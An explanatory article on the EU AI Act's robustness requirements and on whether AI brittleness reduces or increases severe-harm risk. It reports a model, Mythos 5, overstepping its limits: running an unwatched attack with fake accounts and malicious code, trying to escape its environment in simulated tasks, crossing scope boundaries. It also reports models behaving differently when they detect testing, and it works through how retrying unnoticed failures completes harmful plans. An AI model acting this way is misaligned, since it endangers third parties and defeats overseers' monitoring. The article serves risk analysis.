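Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. These systems include many used in medicine, hiring, education and critical infrastructure. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in themselves or their surroundings. The article lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

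Other articles deal with distribution shift more directly. Article 10 requires training and test data to reflect the setting where people will use the system, to the extent that the system's purpose demands it. Article 13 requires developers to tell buyers about foreseeable circumstances that could lower the system's performance. A developer selling a tumor detector to hospitals with different scanners would have to consider both articles.

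The EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness. A developer could satisfy Article 15 with different tests and failure rates depending on what counts as appropriate for the product. That flexibility makes sense for a law that covers both hiring software and medical devices, but it leaves much of what the requirement means in practice to be defined by technical standards.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

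### Whether brittleness makes severe harm less likely

Brittleness could offer some protection against a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. To do severe harm, such a system might have to carry out a long plan while people tried to stop it, and an unreliable system would probably make a mistake. In June, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success. But METR's tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, and developers have since released stronger models.

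How much protection brittleness gives depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time.

| Conditions | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each step | 12% |
| Up to three attempts, and nobody notices failures | 98% |
| Up to three attempts, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the plan | 34% |

Mythos 5's attack resembled the second row for most of its length. The model failed to register with many email providers, get a phone number or find money to pay for one. Nobody was watching, so it could keep trying until it found an email provider that worked. Publishing the software was more visible, and the registry soon removed it. Brittleness therefore protects much better when someone is monitoring for failed attempts.

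The opposing argument is that brittleness makes severe accidents more likely, including accidents in which trained safe behavior fails under new conditions. The Claude incidents are good evidence for this too. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, and all of them had been through safety training. The models mostly obeyed clear prohibitions but failed when the evidence was ambiguous. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when it had just read a clear reminder of which systems were in scope, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

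The problem also appeared outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that Mythos 5 could not complete within its permitted environment, it tried to get out 59% of the time. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to attack anything and other safeguards are running.

These failures don't simply increase with capability. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Training also affected the model's reasoning. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks about respecting boundaries. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

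It is less clear that the improvement would carry over to real systems. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness accounts for much of the gain, the models could behave worse in real settings that they don't mistake for tests.

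Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of brittleness. Unreliable skills make it harder for a model to complete a long harmful plan, but unreliable restraint makes the model more likely to take harmful actions. The first effect weakens as models become able to complete longer tasks, so a more capable model could be more dangerous in unfamiliar conditions than its predecessor if its restraint doesn't become equally robust.
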